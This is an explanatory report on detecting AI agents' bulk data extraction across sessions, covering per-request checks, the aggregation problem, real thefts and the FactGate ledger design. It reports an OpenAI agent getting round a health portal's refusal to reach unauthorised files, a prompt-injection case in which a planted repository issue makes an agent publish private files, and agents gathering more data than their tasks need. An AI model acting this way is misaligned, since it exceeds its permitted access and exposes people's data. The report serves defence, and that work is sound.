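# Detecting bulk data extraction across an AI agent's session

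## Agents, sessions and the checks on a single request

Bulk data extraction means obtaining far more of a dataset than the people who set a task or granted a permission intended to share. The problem is older than AI, since a clerk with a login to a customer database can copy all of it given enough time. An AI agent can copy it much faster, and may do so without anyone having asked for a copy. Each request can be legitimate on its own, so a defender has to judge the whole sequence of requests to detect the copying.

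An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling software tools over many steps. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes the typical design as a language model using tools in a loop. The model issues a call, reads the result and uses it to choose the next call, until it finishes the task or hits a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps. The guide contrasts this with a workflow, in which a programmer has fixed the order of steps in advance. A workflow sends a database much the same queries every day, but an agent's next query depends on what the last one returned, so the people guarding the database can't write down the correct sequence beforehand and compare.

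### One question, five tool calls

A tool is a program that the agent can call, and a tool call is one request to it, such as a database query or a file read. Each call specifies the tool and its arguments, like a customer number. Many agents send their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI models to databases and other services.

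Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* offers a sample task from customer support. Customer 9182 reports three charges for a single purchase, and the agent must find the relevant log entries and determine whether the same fault affected anyone else. It might proceed like this (the steps and counts are invented):

1. The agent calls a customer lookup with the number 9182 and receives one record.
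2. It searches that customer's payments and receives three charges, seconds apart, with the same error code.
3. It searches the payment log for that error code across all customers. The tool reports 130 matches and returns the first 50.
4. It requests the second page and receives 50 more.
5. It requests the third page, receives the last 30, and writes its answer.

The first two calls concern the person who complained. The other three access other people's records because the task required it.

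The last three calls also show pagination, which means returning a long result in numbered or linked pages, one page per request. With linked pages, each reply except the last includes a cursor, a marker that the client sends back to get the next page. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* describes this method for MCP's own listings. With numbered pages, a reply may also give the size of the whole result. For example, the Australian Government standard for web interfaces has a field for the total number of matching records across all pages.

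A model can take in only so much text at once, so Anthropic's tool-writing guide recommends pagination, filtering or truncation for any tool whose replies might be long. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, cuts tool replies off at 25,000 tokens (fragments of words) by default. The guide also suggests steering agents towards many small searches instead of one broad one. Well-built agents therefore routinely make long series of small requests, and a defender cannot treat such a series by itself as a warning sign.

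A session is the run of tool calls that a monitor treats as one unit. The monitor has to define it because the traffic may not identify sessions. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the protocol's session identifier. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any server in a pool can answer it. An application that needs to keep state across calls must do so itself, for instance by issuing a handle that the model passes back as an argument. Developers had asked for the change because it makes services more reliable and easier to scale, but defenders must now work out which calls belong together.

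From here on, this report uses the invented example of a company that holds 200,000 customer records and runs an agent on its support desk. The agent may read any record, because nobody can know beforehand which customer will write in. Each call returns at most 50 records, and the agent may make at most 60 calls a minute. An ordinary session lasts 10 minutes and obtains about 2 new records a minute, or roughly 20 records, which is one ten-thousandth of the table. The limits are far higher than this, and an agent working at them could read the whole table in just over an hour.

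### What the usual checks test

A request from the support agent typically must pass five safeguards. Most are per-request checks, which test each request without regard to earlier ones.

The first check on a request is identity. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client attaches an access token, a string issued by an authorisation server, to every request. The server must confirm that the token is valid and was issued for that particular server, and it rejects an invalid or expired token with a 401 error. The standard makes all of this optional, but a server full of customer records could hardly do without it. An earlier text, Model Context Protocol (2025), required authorisation on every request "even if they are part of the same logical session". This is sound practice because an expired token fails at the next call. However, each check is independent of the previous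 ones, so a token that remains valid is accepted for the hundred-thousandth record just as it was for the first.

Permission is checked separately from identity. The token carries scopes, which are labels such as `files:read` that each stand for a class of actions. If the token lacks the scope a request needs, the server replies with the code 403 and can name the scope the client should request. In practice, people grant wide scopes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a common kind of GitHub token that gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would have been safer for the task at hand, but the user's next task may need the access it leaves out. The support desk has the same problem and solves it the same way, by letting the agent read any record. The check then compares each request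 with that rule but does not count how many requests it has allowed.

Consent has a similar weakness. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, points out that OAuth, the delegation standard that MCP's authorisation uses, captures the owner's consent only once, when access is granted. The agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the owner did not foresee.

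*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels at which to tighten an agent's permissions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the arguments may contain, how much output goes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. Tightening permissions at any of these levels reduces what a single step can reach, but a step that reads 50 permitted records for a plausible reason would still pass, and so would later steps that do the same.

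The row limit caps the number of records in one reply. STIG View's *SRG APP 000439 API 001005* reproduces a security requirement for web interfaces under which an auditor records a failure if an interface exposes unusually large volumes of data "in a single response". Pagination is one of the remedies, and an interface that serves the entire table in pages of 50 would pass. The limit is still useful because it spares the server enormous queries and stops one careless call from returning the whole table. But it checks only the size of the current page, and does not store how many records were sent or whose they were.

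Rate limits are a partial exception because they keep a count of recent calls, with older calls dropping out over time. The support agent can make 60 calls in a minute before it has to wait. *API 04:2023 — Unlimited Resource Consumption*, a summary of one entry in a widely used list of interface risks, recommends such limits on all endpoints as a defence against overload and password guessing. They suit both purposes, but extraction depends on how many different records the agent retrieves, which the counter doesn't measure. A call adds one to the count whether it returns 1 record, 50 records, or a record the agent has already fetched. Since the July release of the Model Context Protocol, a limiter can also work from the method and tool name in a request's header without opening the body. This saves effort, but a limiter that reads only the header has no information about which records the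 agent asked for.

The last check is content scanning, which searches a request or a reply for sensitive strings such as card numbers, passwords and national identity numbers. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) argue that common scanners match patterns and so miss what a phrase implies. "Memorial Sloan Kettering" fits no pattern for personal data, but it is a cancer hospital, so its name in a weather query reveals a probable diagnosis. Scanners can miss explicit identifiers too. Li and Xu's classifier found about 43% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and about 74% after they added a component that recognises names and other entities. They measured this on what agents send to tools, and replies may be no easier to scan.

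Every customer record contains a name and contact details, and an agent on a support desk needs them to do its job, so the operator has to let them through. The scanner can't distinguish the record of the customer who wrote in from the record of one who didn't, because both contain the same kinds of data. A better scanner wouldn't fix this, because which record the agent needs depends on the task, and the records don't include the task.

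A log of tool calls could supply the memory that these checks lack, but *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) observes that the MCP specification does not require anyone to keep one. Even with a complete log, a program would still have to add up the entries to detect bulk extraction.

### Extraction and exfiltration

Exfiltration is the movement of data to a place or party that is not authorised to have it. It can happen without bulk extraction, and bulk extraction can happen without it, although people often use "exfiltration" loosely for any large theft of data. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, lists Collection (gathering data of interest) and Exfiltration (stealing it) as separate tactics.

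Bulk extraction and exfiltration can happen separately. If the support agent reads 30,000 customer records while looking into a billing fault and saves a summary on the company's own server, that is bulk extraction, even though no data has left the company. The company now has a second store of personal data, in the agent's working text and perhaps in its transcripts, that nobody planned for or protects. If the agent emails one customer's record to a stranger, that is exfiltration, but the count of records read would look normal.

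Data can also leave a little at a time. MITRE's *Exfiltration* notes that attackers may limit the size of each transmission. Small leaks can also happen without an attacker. Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday tasks and found that 81–88% of tool calls contained private details the tool did not need. For example, an agent put a cancer centre's full street address into a weather query that required only a city. Even with explicit privacy instructions, 36–76% of calls still contained such details. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all since superseded, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the mistake is simple enough to recur.

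Monitoring what a session reads serves a different purpose from monitoring what it sends. Counting the records a session reads gives a defender a chance to intervene before any data leaves. It does little to prevent a single record from going out in the wrong email, so the company also needs controls on where data may go.

### Three ways extraction starts

A dishonest user is the most familiar source. An employee, or someone with an employee's password, tells the agent to fetch records for a purpose the company would not approve, and the agent does so. Narayan and colleagues use the term "direct sequential attack" for the general form, a series of individually permitted requests that together do harm. They traced their framework by hand through published attack scenarios and have not yet built a working system, but their classification does not depend on the detector.

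In the second case, the user is innocent and the attack comes from text the agent reads. An agent reads web pages, support tickets and emails, and a language model cannot reliably tell information in such text from instructions. In one scenario that Narayan and colleagues trace, an attacker plants a malicious issue in a public code repository. A developer's agent reads the issue, follows its instructions, opens private files and posts their contents publicly. A support desk is exposed to the same attack because strangers write the tickets.

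In the third case, nobody intends harm, but the agent collects more data than its honest task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an audit of what agents acquire rather than what they disclose, sorts this behaviour into types. In one, the agent queries a longer period than the task needs and picks up out-of-date records. In another, it requests a broad set of fields when a narrow one would have been enough. Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), labelling each tool with its level of privilege helps somewhat, especially when the agent is also told to use the least privilege. The paper still describes the labels as a complement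 to outside enforcement.

In a public case from June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had refused the agent certain information and the agent found a way round the refusal. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. This was not bulk extraction, and the portal's checks did refuse the agent some information. But an agent could extract data in bulk from the same honest motive, trying to answer a question that doesn't specify where to stop.

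That last difficulty applies to agents generally. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists open problems in limiting agents to necessary data, including how to determine what data a task stated in ordinary language requires. "Find out whether any other customers were affected" might need 130 log entries or every account in the company, and a careful employee could defend either reading.

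All three sources can leave the same trace on the server, a long run of permitted reads, so a monitor that judges sessions by that trace will flag some legitimate sessions and miss some extraction sessions. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that the monitor flags, so a rate of 1% over 1,000 ordinary support sessions means 10 false alarms. The detection rate is the share of extraction sessions that the monitor flags, and a company can estimate it only from known or staged cases. The share of alarms that are real depends on both rates and on how common extraction is.

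## Why permitted requests can add up to bulk extraction

The support agent can retrieve up to 50 records a call and make up to 60 calls a minute. At those limits, it can retrieve all 200,000 records in the customer table in 4,000 calls, which take 67 minutes. That is 3,000 records a minute, 1,500 times as many as in an ordinary session, yet each call passes the same checks as a lookup for one customer with a billing complaint.

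The obvious response is to shrink the page, which slows both bulk extraction and legitimate work. With N records in the table, k records on a page and r calls a minute, a sweep takes N ÷ (k × r) minutes, so a page one-fifth the size makes the sweep take five times as long. The last column below shows the effect on the earlier billing example, in which the agent needed 130 log entries to find out who else had been overcharged.

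| Records per page | Calls to read the whole table | Time at 60 calls a minute | Calls to fetch 130 log entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,000 | 67 minutes | 3 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 5.6 hours | 13 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 2.3 days | 130 |

Compared with pages of 50, pages of 10 give the company more than four extra hours to notice a sweep, but this helps only if a person or a program is watching the total. Even an unfinished sweep can do plenty of damage. Extracting a tenth of the table, or 20,000 people's records, takes under 7 minutes with pages of 50 and 33 minutes with pages of 10.

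In this example, no per-minute limit can both allow ordinary bursts of work and make a sweep impractical. For a full sweep to take at least 30 days, the company must limit the agent to about 4.6 records a minute, a little over twice the ordinary average. At that rate, a customer would wait 28 minutes for the 130 log entries. A limit on the running total could allow the bursts and stop the sweep, since 130 records is a tiny total however fast they arrive, but the company would have to track that total.

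### From each record to all of them

The case for keeping one rests on a short argument:

1. The rules permit each request that the agent makes.
2. The company granted that permission for a need that concerns few records at a time.
3. The whole set of records can do harm that no single record does.
4. So permission to read each record does not imply permission to read all of them.

"The agent may read any record" can mean that the agent may read each record individually, or that it may read all of them together. The company allowed the first when it set up the support desk. It probably never considered the second, and a permission system that checks one record at a time gives the company no way to specify whether the agent may read them all.

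The argument fails when any of its premises is false. A nightly backup needs every record, so premise 2 is false in that case. Premise 3 is false for a published price list, since a complete copy of it harms nobody.

Database security researchers were working on premise 3 by the late 1980s and called it the aggregation problem. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) write in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that releasing a limited part of an information resource often poses no risk, while releasing a sufficiently large part might. In a survey for the US National Computer Security Center, *NCSC Technical Report*, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues use a definition from a 1989 paper by Lunt, in which aggregation is the situation where people explicitly treat a collection of data items as more highly classified than the items in it.

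Lunt's paper is also the survey's source for the traditional example, an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole although each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the agency means to protect its total staffing, the strength of each department or the identities of employees with special skills, and they insist that an organisation answer that question before it writes such a rule.

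Another of their examples is a communications network. News that one circuit has failed is not sensitive, and an adversary who knows of one or two failures can't do much with them. But an adversary who knows of every current failure may be able to tell that the network temporarily depends on a single link, which no individual outage report shows, and can attack that link.

The telephone book, the circuits and the support table are cases of cardinal aggregation, where the problem comes from having many records of the same kind. The survey distinguishes this from data association, where the link between two different items is sensitive, such as the link between an employee's name and salary. Designers can handle data association by labelling the link and restricting access to it. Ashby and colleagues wrote that effective mechanisms for cardinal aggregation were still a research issue, and that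 some researchers thought cardinal aggregation policies were unsound to begin with, citing a 1991 paper by Meadows.

The point at which permitted requests become bulk extraction is hard to define. The US Army treated facts about each of its units as unclassified and the full list of units as classified, and it was hard to get anyone to decide how many units a list could contain before it became secret. The company with the support desk has the same problem. Twenty records in a session is fine and 200,000 is not, but nobody can say exactly where between them the total becomes excessive. Wherever the company sets the limit, it will misjudge some sessions near it, but it can still distinguish sessions far below the limit from those far above it.

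The old research also differs from the agent's case because it concerned classified information reaching people without the clearance to see it. Ashby and colleagues set aside people who have the clearance but no job-related need for a particular item, which is much closer to the support agent's position. They note that with paper files, the person holding a document enforces this informal need-to-know by deciding whether to hand it over. A clerk would probably question a request for a four-hundredth file, but no person makes that decision when a server returns a four-hundredth page.

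### Two objections

In access-control systems, an agent that may read each record in a table may read all of them. If the agent read the whole table, an auditor who checked the log against the rules would find no violation. An administrator might therefore argue that the company accepted the risk when it made every record readable by the agent.

But the company accepted a risk in exchange for a benefit. When the agent reads 20 records to resolve a complaint, the customer gets an answer, whereas the 5,000th record adds to the exposure without contributing to any answer. The argument can therefore still hold with a weaker third premise. Even if the harm from a sweep were only the sum of many small harms, with nothing extra from the collection as a whole, the company would get nothing in return for nearly all of that harm.

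A small risk can also become a near-certainty as an agent reads more records. Suppose one customer record in 2,000 contains a password that somebody pasted into a message by mistake. An ordinary session of 20 records has about a 1% chance of including such a password. The whole table contains about 100, and anyone who has it can find them with a text search. A company could reasonably accept the 1% chance and still refuse to hand over the 100 passwords.

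The other objection is that the problem comes from careless permissions. If the agent could read only what its task required, it would have nothing extra to collect.

Narrower permissions reduce the largest possible loss. Suppose the company divides its customers into ten regions and gives each agent access to one. A sweep can then obtain at most 20,000 records, and the company should make that improvement whatever else it does. But the sweep takes only 400 calls and less than 7 minutes, and the check within the region still doesn't account for the total number of records retrieved. Narrower permissions eliminate the problem only if the company can limit them to what the task needs before the agent starts.

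It probably can for a password reset, because the customer's number comes with the request, but it can't in the billing example, where the agent learned that it needed 130 other entries only after it had looked at the first customer's payments and found the error code. The old aggregation rules arose from the same conflict. Ashby and colleagues list four things an organisation needs, including protecting its information, giving employees the information their jobs require and keeping operations efficient, and observe that these often conflict. Treating every circuit failure as a secret would have protected the network's weak points but made repairs very awkward.

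Wu (2026) applies the argument to AI agents in *FactGate*, a design for a gateway between agents and company databases. Wu claims that per-query authorisation "does not compose", meaning that each query in a series can be acceptable even though their combined result is not. In normal operation, an agent may ask for some columns now and others later, fetch overlapping pages, retry after an error, reword a query or delegate part of the work to a helper.

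According to Wu, counting rows or bytes instead of calls doesn't solve the problem either. An average over millions of records can count as a single row, and the number of bytes depends on how the server encodes the reply. So a company may have several limits working as designed and still not know what share of its customers one task has accessed data about.

### A limit on one call in the memorywire specification

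Designers can see the danger of a single huge request and still set no limit on a series of requests. A recent example comes from agent memory. Many agents store facts from earlier conversations, so a user who mentioned a peanut allergy in May doesn't have to repeat it in June. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for requests to these stores, so that an agent can switch between suppliers' memory software.

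In this format, an agent reads its memory with an operation called recall. It submits a query, and the store returns the best matches, 5 by default and 1,000 at most. Munirathinam writes that the maximum exists "so a single call cannot drain a store", but acknowledges in the same threat analysis that a caller with the right agent identifier can still extract everything the agent has stored, because the first version doesn't limit the rate of recalls or require approval for reads.

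With the cap, sweeping a store of 200,000 memories takes at least 200 calls. The real number would be higher because recall returns the closest matches to a query, so successive replies would overlap. The median recall in Munirathinam's benchmark took 41 milliseconds, and at that speed 200 calls take about 8 seconds. The benchmark ran on a laptop with a store of only 100 facts, and a large store would be slower, but even if each call took a hundred times as long, 200 calls would take under 15 minutes.

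The format is much stricter about changes than about reads. A request to delete memories must identify them or supply a filter, which guards against deleting everything by accident. An operator can also require a person's approval before the agent writes, deletes or merges a memory. Munirathinam describes leaving reads out of this approval system as a trade-off in the first version. The priority is understandable because an attacker who plants a false memory can do lasting harm, but attackers also have reason to steal a store full of private conversations.

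Each request carries the agent's identifier, and the router that forwards requests keeps no state for a session. This design helps make the format portable between systems, but it also makes the gap harder to close, because the router has no running total of what a session has read. An audit log records each recall, so an operator could discover a fast extraction afterwards. Munirathinam plans to add recall budgets for each agent in version 0.2 of the draft.

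### The Salesloft Drift theft

In two real cases, permitted requests added up to an enormous total. Neither was an AI agent's session. Thieves carried out one and university researchers the other, and both groups meant to collect data in bulk. An agent might reach the same result by misjudging an honest task, and it might work less methodically. But the defender would be in the same position, because the server would still receive a valid credential and requests of a kind it is built to answer.

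Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where companies store client records. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens that connect Drift to other services.

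An attacker then used the stolen tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group, found that the attacker exported "large volumes" of data from numerous companies, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. The report doesn't give the total number of records. The group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

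The tokens were genuine, so the system accepted them as it would have from Drift itself. None of the affected companies had agreed to this use of them. Premise 1 of the argument holds here only in the limited sense that the system permitted the requests, but a per-request check can test only for that permission.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet-services company among the victims, published a detailed timeline of its own part in the theft:

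- On 12 August the attacker logged in to its Salesforce system and listed the kinds of record there.
- Over the next two days the attacker studied the structure of the support cases, counted the accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the system's limits on requests.
- On 16 August the attacker came back to count the support cases.
- On 17 August the attacker ran one bulk export job and, in just over three minutes, took the text of the cases.

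Cloudflare's response began only on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the abuse. The two vendors had revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft announced the same day that it had detected a "security issue" in Drift, according to Salesforce Ben, a Salesforce news site, but the Google report does not explain what first revealed the theft. The attacker had deleted the export job to hide it, so Cloudflare's investigators had to reconstruct the sequence from the remaining logs.

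The Cloudflare theft is weak evidence about pagination, because most of the data was taken in one large export rather than thousands of small pages. An alarm on the size of a single job might have caught it, and Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for large exports. Tighter permissions would probably have helped too, since a website chatbot has little apparent need to export the text of every support case. The activity in the days before the export is more instructive. Counting support cases and looking up a system's limits are both ordinary actions, and they look like preparation for a theft only when viewed together.

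The theft also illustrates how a large collection can expose secrets that rarely appear in individual records. A support worker reading a few cases a day might go a long time without seeing an access token. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services, which customers could have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse.

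### The WhatsApp enumeration

The WhatsApp case depended much more on pure repetition. When people install the app, they can let it upload the phone numbers in their address book, and WhatsApp's servers reply with the ones that have accounts. The service needs this function so that new users can find their friends. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) tested how many numbers someone could check this way.

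The team, mostly at the University of Vienna, generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries. Between mid-December 2024 and mid-April 2025, it checked them all from a single university server, using five sessions. Each query held 50,000 numbers, so the first pass needed roughly 1.3 million queries. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second, and at that speed five sessions need about three weeks for the whole list. The researchers found 3.5 billion accounts, and in later passes they collected encryption keys and any public profile pictures and texts.

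The researchers made no attempt to disguise their traffic, and the address they kept open for complaints received none. WhatsApp did not block them, apart from one temporary ban that they attributed to their own error. The company learned of the collection from the researchers, who reported it to its parent, Meta, on 14 April 2025. They had already warned Meta about missing rate limits in September 2024, before the enumeration began. Meta closed the April report as "not applicable", and in July the researchers could still run the enumeration from the same machine. Substantial discussions began only after 30 August, when Meta asked the team to postpone publication.

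The weakness was already known. Gegenhuber and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment that tested 10 million numbers on WhatsApp in under two and a half hours, and a 2021 study that tested 50.5 million American numbers over 34 days. They never ran into an effective rate limit in their own work, so their results don't show that rate limits are useless. A strict limit would have slowed them a great deal, as it would slow the support agent.

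Still, it is hard to find better evidence for premise 3. From a single reply, someone learns that a friend uses WhatsApp. From the full set, the researchers could identify active numbers in China, Myanmar and North Korea, where the authorities ban the app and users may face severe penalties. They also found that many supposedly separate accounts shared encryption keys, a sign of faulty software or fraud that nobody could discover by looking at one account. The researchers deleted the data before publishing.

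WhatsApp's official statement described the information as basic and public, and said the researchers had compiled it in a way that "exceeded our intended limits". So the company considered the total excessive, even though its servers had answered the queries that produced it. By early October 2025 it had tightened its rate limits and begun to estimate how many different accounts each user had looked up since opening their own. A strict cap on queries alone would have interfered with normal use, because a phone that keeps checking the same contacts can make many queries about very few people.

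## Counting what a session has taken

A company that wants a running total for its support agent has to choose what to count, as WhatsApp did when it counted different accounts as well as queries. The company could count requests, rows, bytes or distinct records, or it could measure coverage, the number of distinct records as a share of the whole table. The same sessions can rank quite differently depending on the measure.

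### Where each measure misleads

Suppose the support agent reads 100 pages of 50 rows, and each page after the first repeats the last 25 rows of the page before. The replies contain 5,000 rows but only 50 + 99 × 25 = 2,525 distinct records, because each page after the first adds only 25 new ones. Without the overlap, the agent could have fetched the same records in 51 pages, with about half as many rows. A limit of 4,000 rows would stop the first session and allow the second, although both request the same records.

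The table below compares that session with four others, all invented.

| Session | Requests | Rows returned | Distinct records obtained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support session | 25 | 30 | 20 | 0.01% |
| Checking one payment every second for 10 minutes | 600 | 600 | 1 | 0.0005% |
| 100 half-overlapping pages | 100 | 5,000 | 2,525 | 1.3% |
| Average spending of all customers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
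| Full sweep of the table | 4,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100% |

A request counter would score the payment check as six times worse than the overlapping pages, even though the agent looked at only one customer during the check. A row counter makes a similar but smaller error because it counts a record again each time the agent retrieves it.

Counting bytes is no better. If a customer record takes up a kilobyte, the 2,525 records total about 2.5 megabytes, and a single scanned contract in one customer's file could be larger. Still, a monitor on an encrypted network connection may be able to measure only bytes, and an enormous transfer is worth investigating.

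The distinct-record count is the best starting point for detecting bulk extraction. A row counter adds up the sizes of S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, the sets of records in successive replies, while a distinct-record counter takes the size of their union. The distinct-record count therefore stays the same when the agent rereads a record or splits a query into smaller pages. It also takes little memory, since storing one bit for each of the 200,000 customers requires only 25 kilobytes per session.

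But the distinct-record count includes each record only once, no matter how many of its fields the agent reads. If an agent fetched every customer's name and then every customer's phone number, the count would reach 200,000 after the first pass and not rise during the second. Counting cells, meaning single fields of single records, would capture the second pass as well. It wouldn't help with the average in the fourth row of the table, which is calculated from every customer's record but returns none of them.

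The monitor also needs a reliable way to identify each record. If a tool returns a prose summary of 40 complaints, the reply may contain no customer numbers. If the agent opens a spreadsheet of 10,000 customers, a monitor that counts files will add one to its total. And if a customer moves house between two lookups, somebody has to decide whether the new address counts as a new item.

Coverage helps to spot a session that is approaching a complete copy, but it depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The 2,525 records are 1.3% of the company's customers but could be every customer in one town. Low coverage can still involve many people, since 1% of the 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts would be 35 million people. Full coverage can also be harmless, as when an agent reads a list of the company's 12 offices. It therefore helps to track the absolute count alongside coverage, and to calculate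 coverage separately for any group that would be sensitive as a whole.

### How many records count as bulk

Once a unit is chosen, the next question is how many are too many. The US government had to answer it for a rule on selling Americans' data or otherwise giving access to it. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect on 8 April 2025. It prohibits or restricts certain data transactions with countries of concern, such as China and Russia, and with people and companies tied to them. Most of its provisions apply only to bulk data, which it defines separately for each type of data.

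| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

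When a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies, so a file with both fingerprints and health data counts as bulk once it covers more than 1,000 people. The definition still covers data that has been anonymised or encrypted.

The rule also adds up transactions from the preceding 12 months involving the same American party and the same foreign party. Six transfers that each cover a different 20,000 people are individually far below the threshold for linked identifiers, but together they cover 120,000 people and exceed it. The thresholds are numbers of people, so on a natural reading someone who appears in two transfers counts once, although the definition is not explicit about this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* still listed the definition of "bulk", section 202.205, on 15 July 2026.

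The Department of Justice set the thresholds only by order of magnitude, because it said experience so far didn't allow a reliable analysis any finer than that. During the consultation, some people said the thresholds were too high, and others said they were too low or should be zero. The department asked each of them for evidence and received nothing that would support one number over another. It argued for low thresholds on the grounds that a sample of no more than 10% of a population can be enough to draw conclusions about the whole, so a partial copy can reveal a good deal about people who aren't in it.

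The rule would not apply to the support agent's work inside the company. Even a foreign sale of the customer table might fall outside these thresholds, because the definition of linked identifiers excludes contact details linked only to other contact details, such as names with email addresses. The exclusion would not apply if each record also held the customer's IP address.

So the company can adopt the rule's method more easily than its numbers. Counting people, setting lower limits for more sensitive data and adding up separate transfers all make sense for an agent, but a limit of 100,000 would let the agent take half the table before anyone looked. The right limit depends on how much harm false alarms and missed thefts would do, and the best starting point is the 20 records of an ordinary session.

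### How FactGate keeps its ledger

FactGate, Wu's gateway, counts cells and also handles averages. Its unit is the fact, such as the existence of one row or the value of one field in that row. When a person approves a task, the approval sets which data the agent may query and how many facts of each kind the task may use. The agent then queries a frozen copy of the data, so a value can't change between two queries and count twice.

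FactGate keeps three sets of facts for each task:

- Result facts are the values that appear in the answers.
- Dependency facts are the rows and values that the answers were derived from, whether or not the agent saw them.
- Outcome facts record what the agent asked. Each condition in a query is one fact, and the complete query together with its result is another.

An average over 200,000 customers adds one value to the first set but hundreds of thousands to the second. In one of Wu's tests, a query returned only 9 values in 3 rows but depended on 1,200,000 facts.

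When the agent submits a query, FactGate goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the approval still covers the query and looks for an identical earlier one. An exact repeat gets the stored answer.
2. For a new query, it runs the query and a companion query that identifies the facts involved. It withholds the answer for now.
3. It compares the facts with the task's ledger, which any helper agents share, and keeps only those that are new.
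4. It checks whether all three totals would stay within their budgets. In symbols, if K is the set already in the ledger, F the set for this query and B the budget, it requires |K ∪ F| ≤ B for each kind of fact.
5. If all three fit, it updates the ledger in a single operation and only then releases the answer. If any one doesn't fit, it refuses the whole query and adds nothing to the ledger.

The last step uses a single operation because several queries may arrive together. Otherwise, two queries for 100 facts each could both go through when the budget had room for only 100 more. A separate budget limits the number of attempts, including refused queries.

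Wu illustrates the accounting with a five-row table with fields for an identifier, a department and an amount. The agent first asks for the identifiers and amounts in department S, which has three rows. The answer contains 3 × 2 = 6 values, which count as 6 result facts. Each row contributes four dependency facts, which are the row itself, the department value that the condition tested and the two values in the answer, for a total of 12. The condition and the complete query count as 2 outcome facts.

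The agent then asks several more questions, under budgets of 6, 12 and 7.

| Query | New result facts | New dependency facts | New outcome facts | Ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and amounts in department S | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6, 12, 2 |
| The same data in two queries, one field each | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6, 12, 4 |
| A page with two of the three rows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6, 12, 5 |
| The same department, amounts above 5 only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6, 12, 7 |
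| An exact repeat of an earlier query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6, 12, 7 |
| Department T | over budget | over budget | over budget | refused; still 6, 12, 7 |

Splitting the first query adds no result or dependency facts because the agent already has all the values. It adds 2 outcome facts because the two parts are new questions, although the condition on the department is an old one. The order of the queries does not change the total. Wu had FactGate answer a complete query and then return the same data in pages, then reversed the order, and the ledger ended at the same figures both times.

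The protection depends on the size of the budgets. FactGate's default for one class of task allows 2,000,000 result facts and 128 outcome facts. Wu calculates that an agent with those budgets could copy a table of 100,000 rows and 16 fields in 100 pages, which takes 1,600,000 values and 100 queries. The support agent would get much less because its pages hold only 50 records each, so it would run out of outcome facts after 128 pages, or 6,400 customers. That is still 320 times what an ordinary session needs. If each customer record had ten fields, a budget of 2,000 result facts would stop the agent at 200 customers. It would also leave room for the 130 log entries in the billing example, if those entries were no longer than customer records.

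### What the tests of FactGate found

FactGate is a prototype by a single author, Wu, who works at China Telecom Global. No company has put it into production. Its accounting passed the checks in all 9,393 measurements, which Wu took on one laptop-class computer. Most of those checks compare the accounting with that of a second program Wu wrote from the same specification, so they are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but they can't reveal a mistake in the rules.

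The most useful experiment compares the ledger with simpler counters. Wu wrote a sequence of 100 queries to a small table of expenses, many of which requested further pages of results or reworded or repeated earlier queries. Only 16 queries added new facts, and the full sequence used 18 distinct dependency facts. Each system's budget was about 70% of what the full sequence used, measured in the unit that system counts. FactGate was limited to 12 dependency facts, with similar limits on the other two sets, while the row counter was limited to 175 rows and the query counter to 70 queries.

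Wu ran the sequence in three different orders. Both counters let the agent reach all 18 dependency facts every time, while FactGate never allowed more than 12. A budget on result facts alone also did not limit the dependency facts, which supports keeping a separate set for them.

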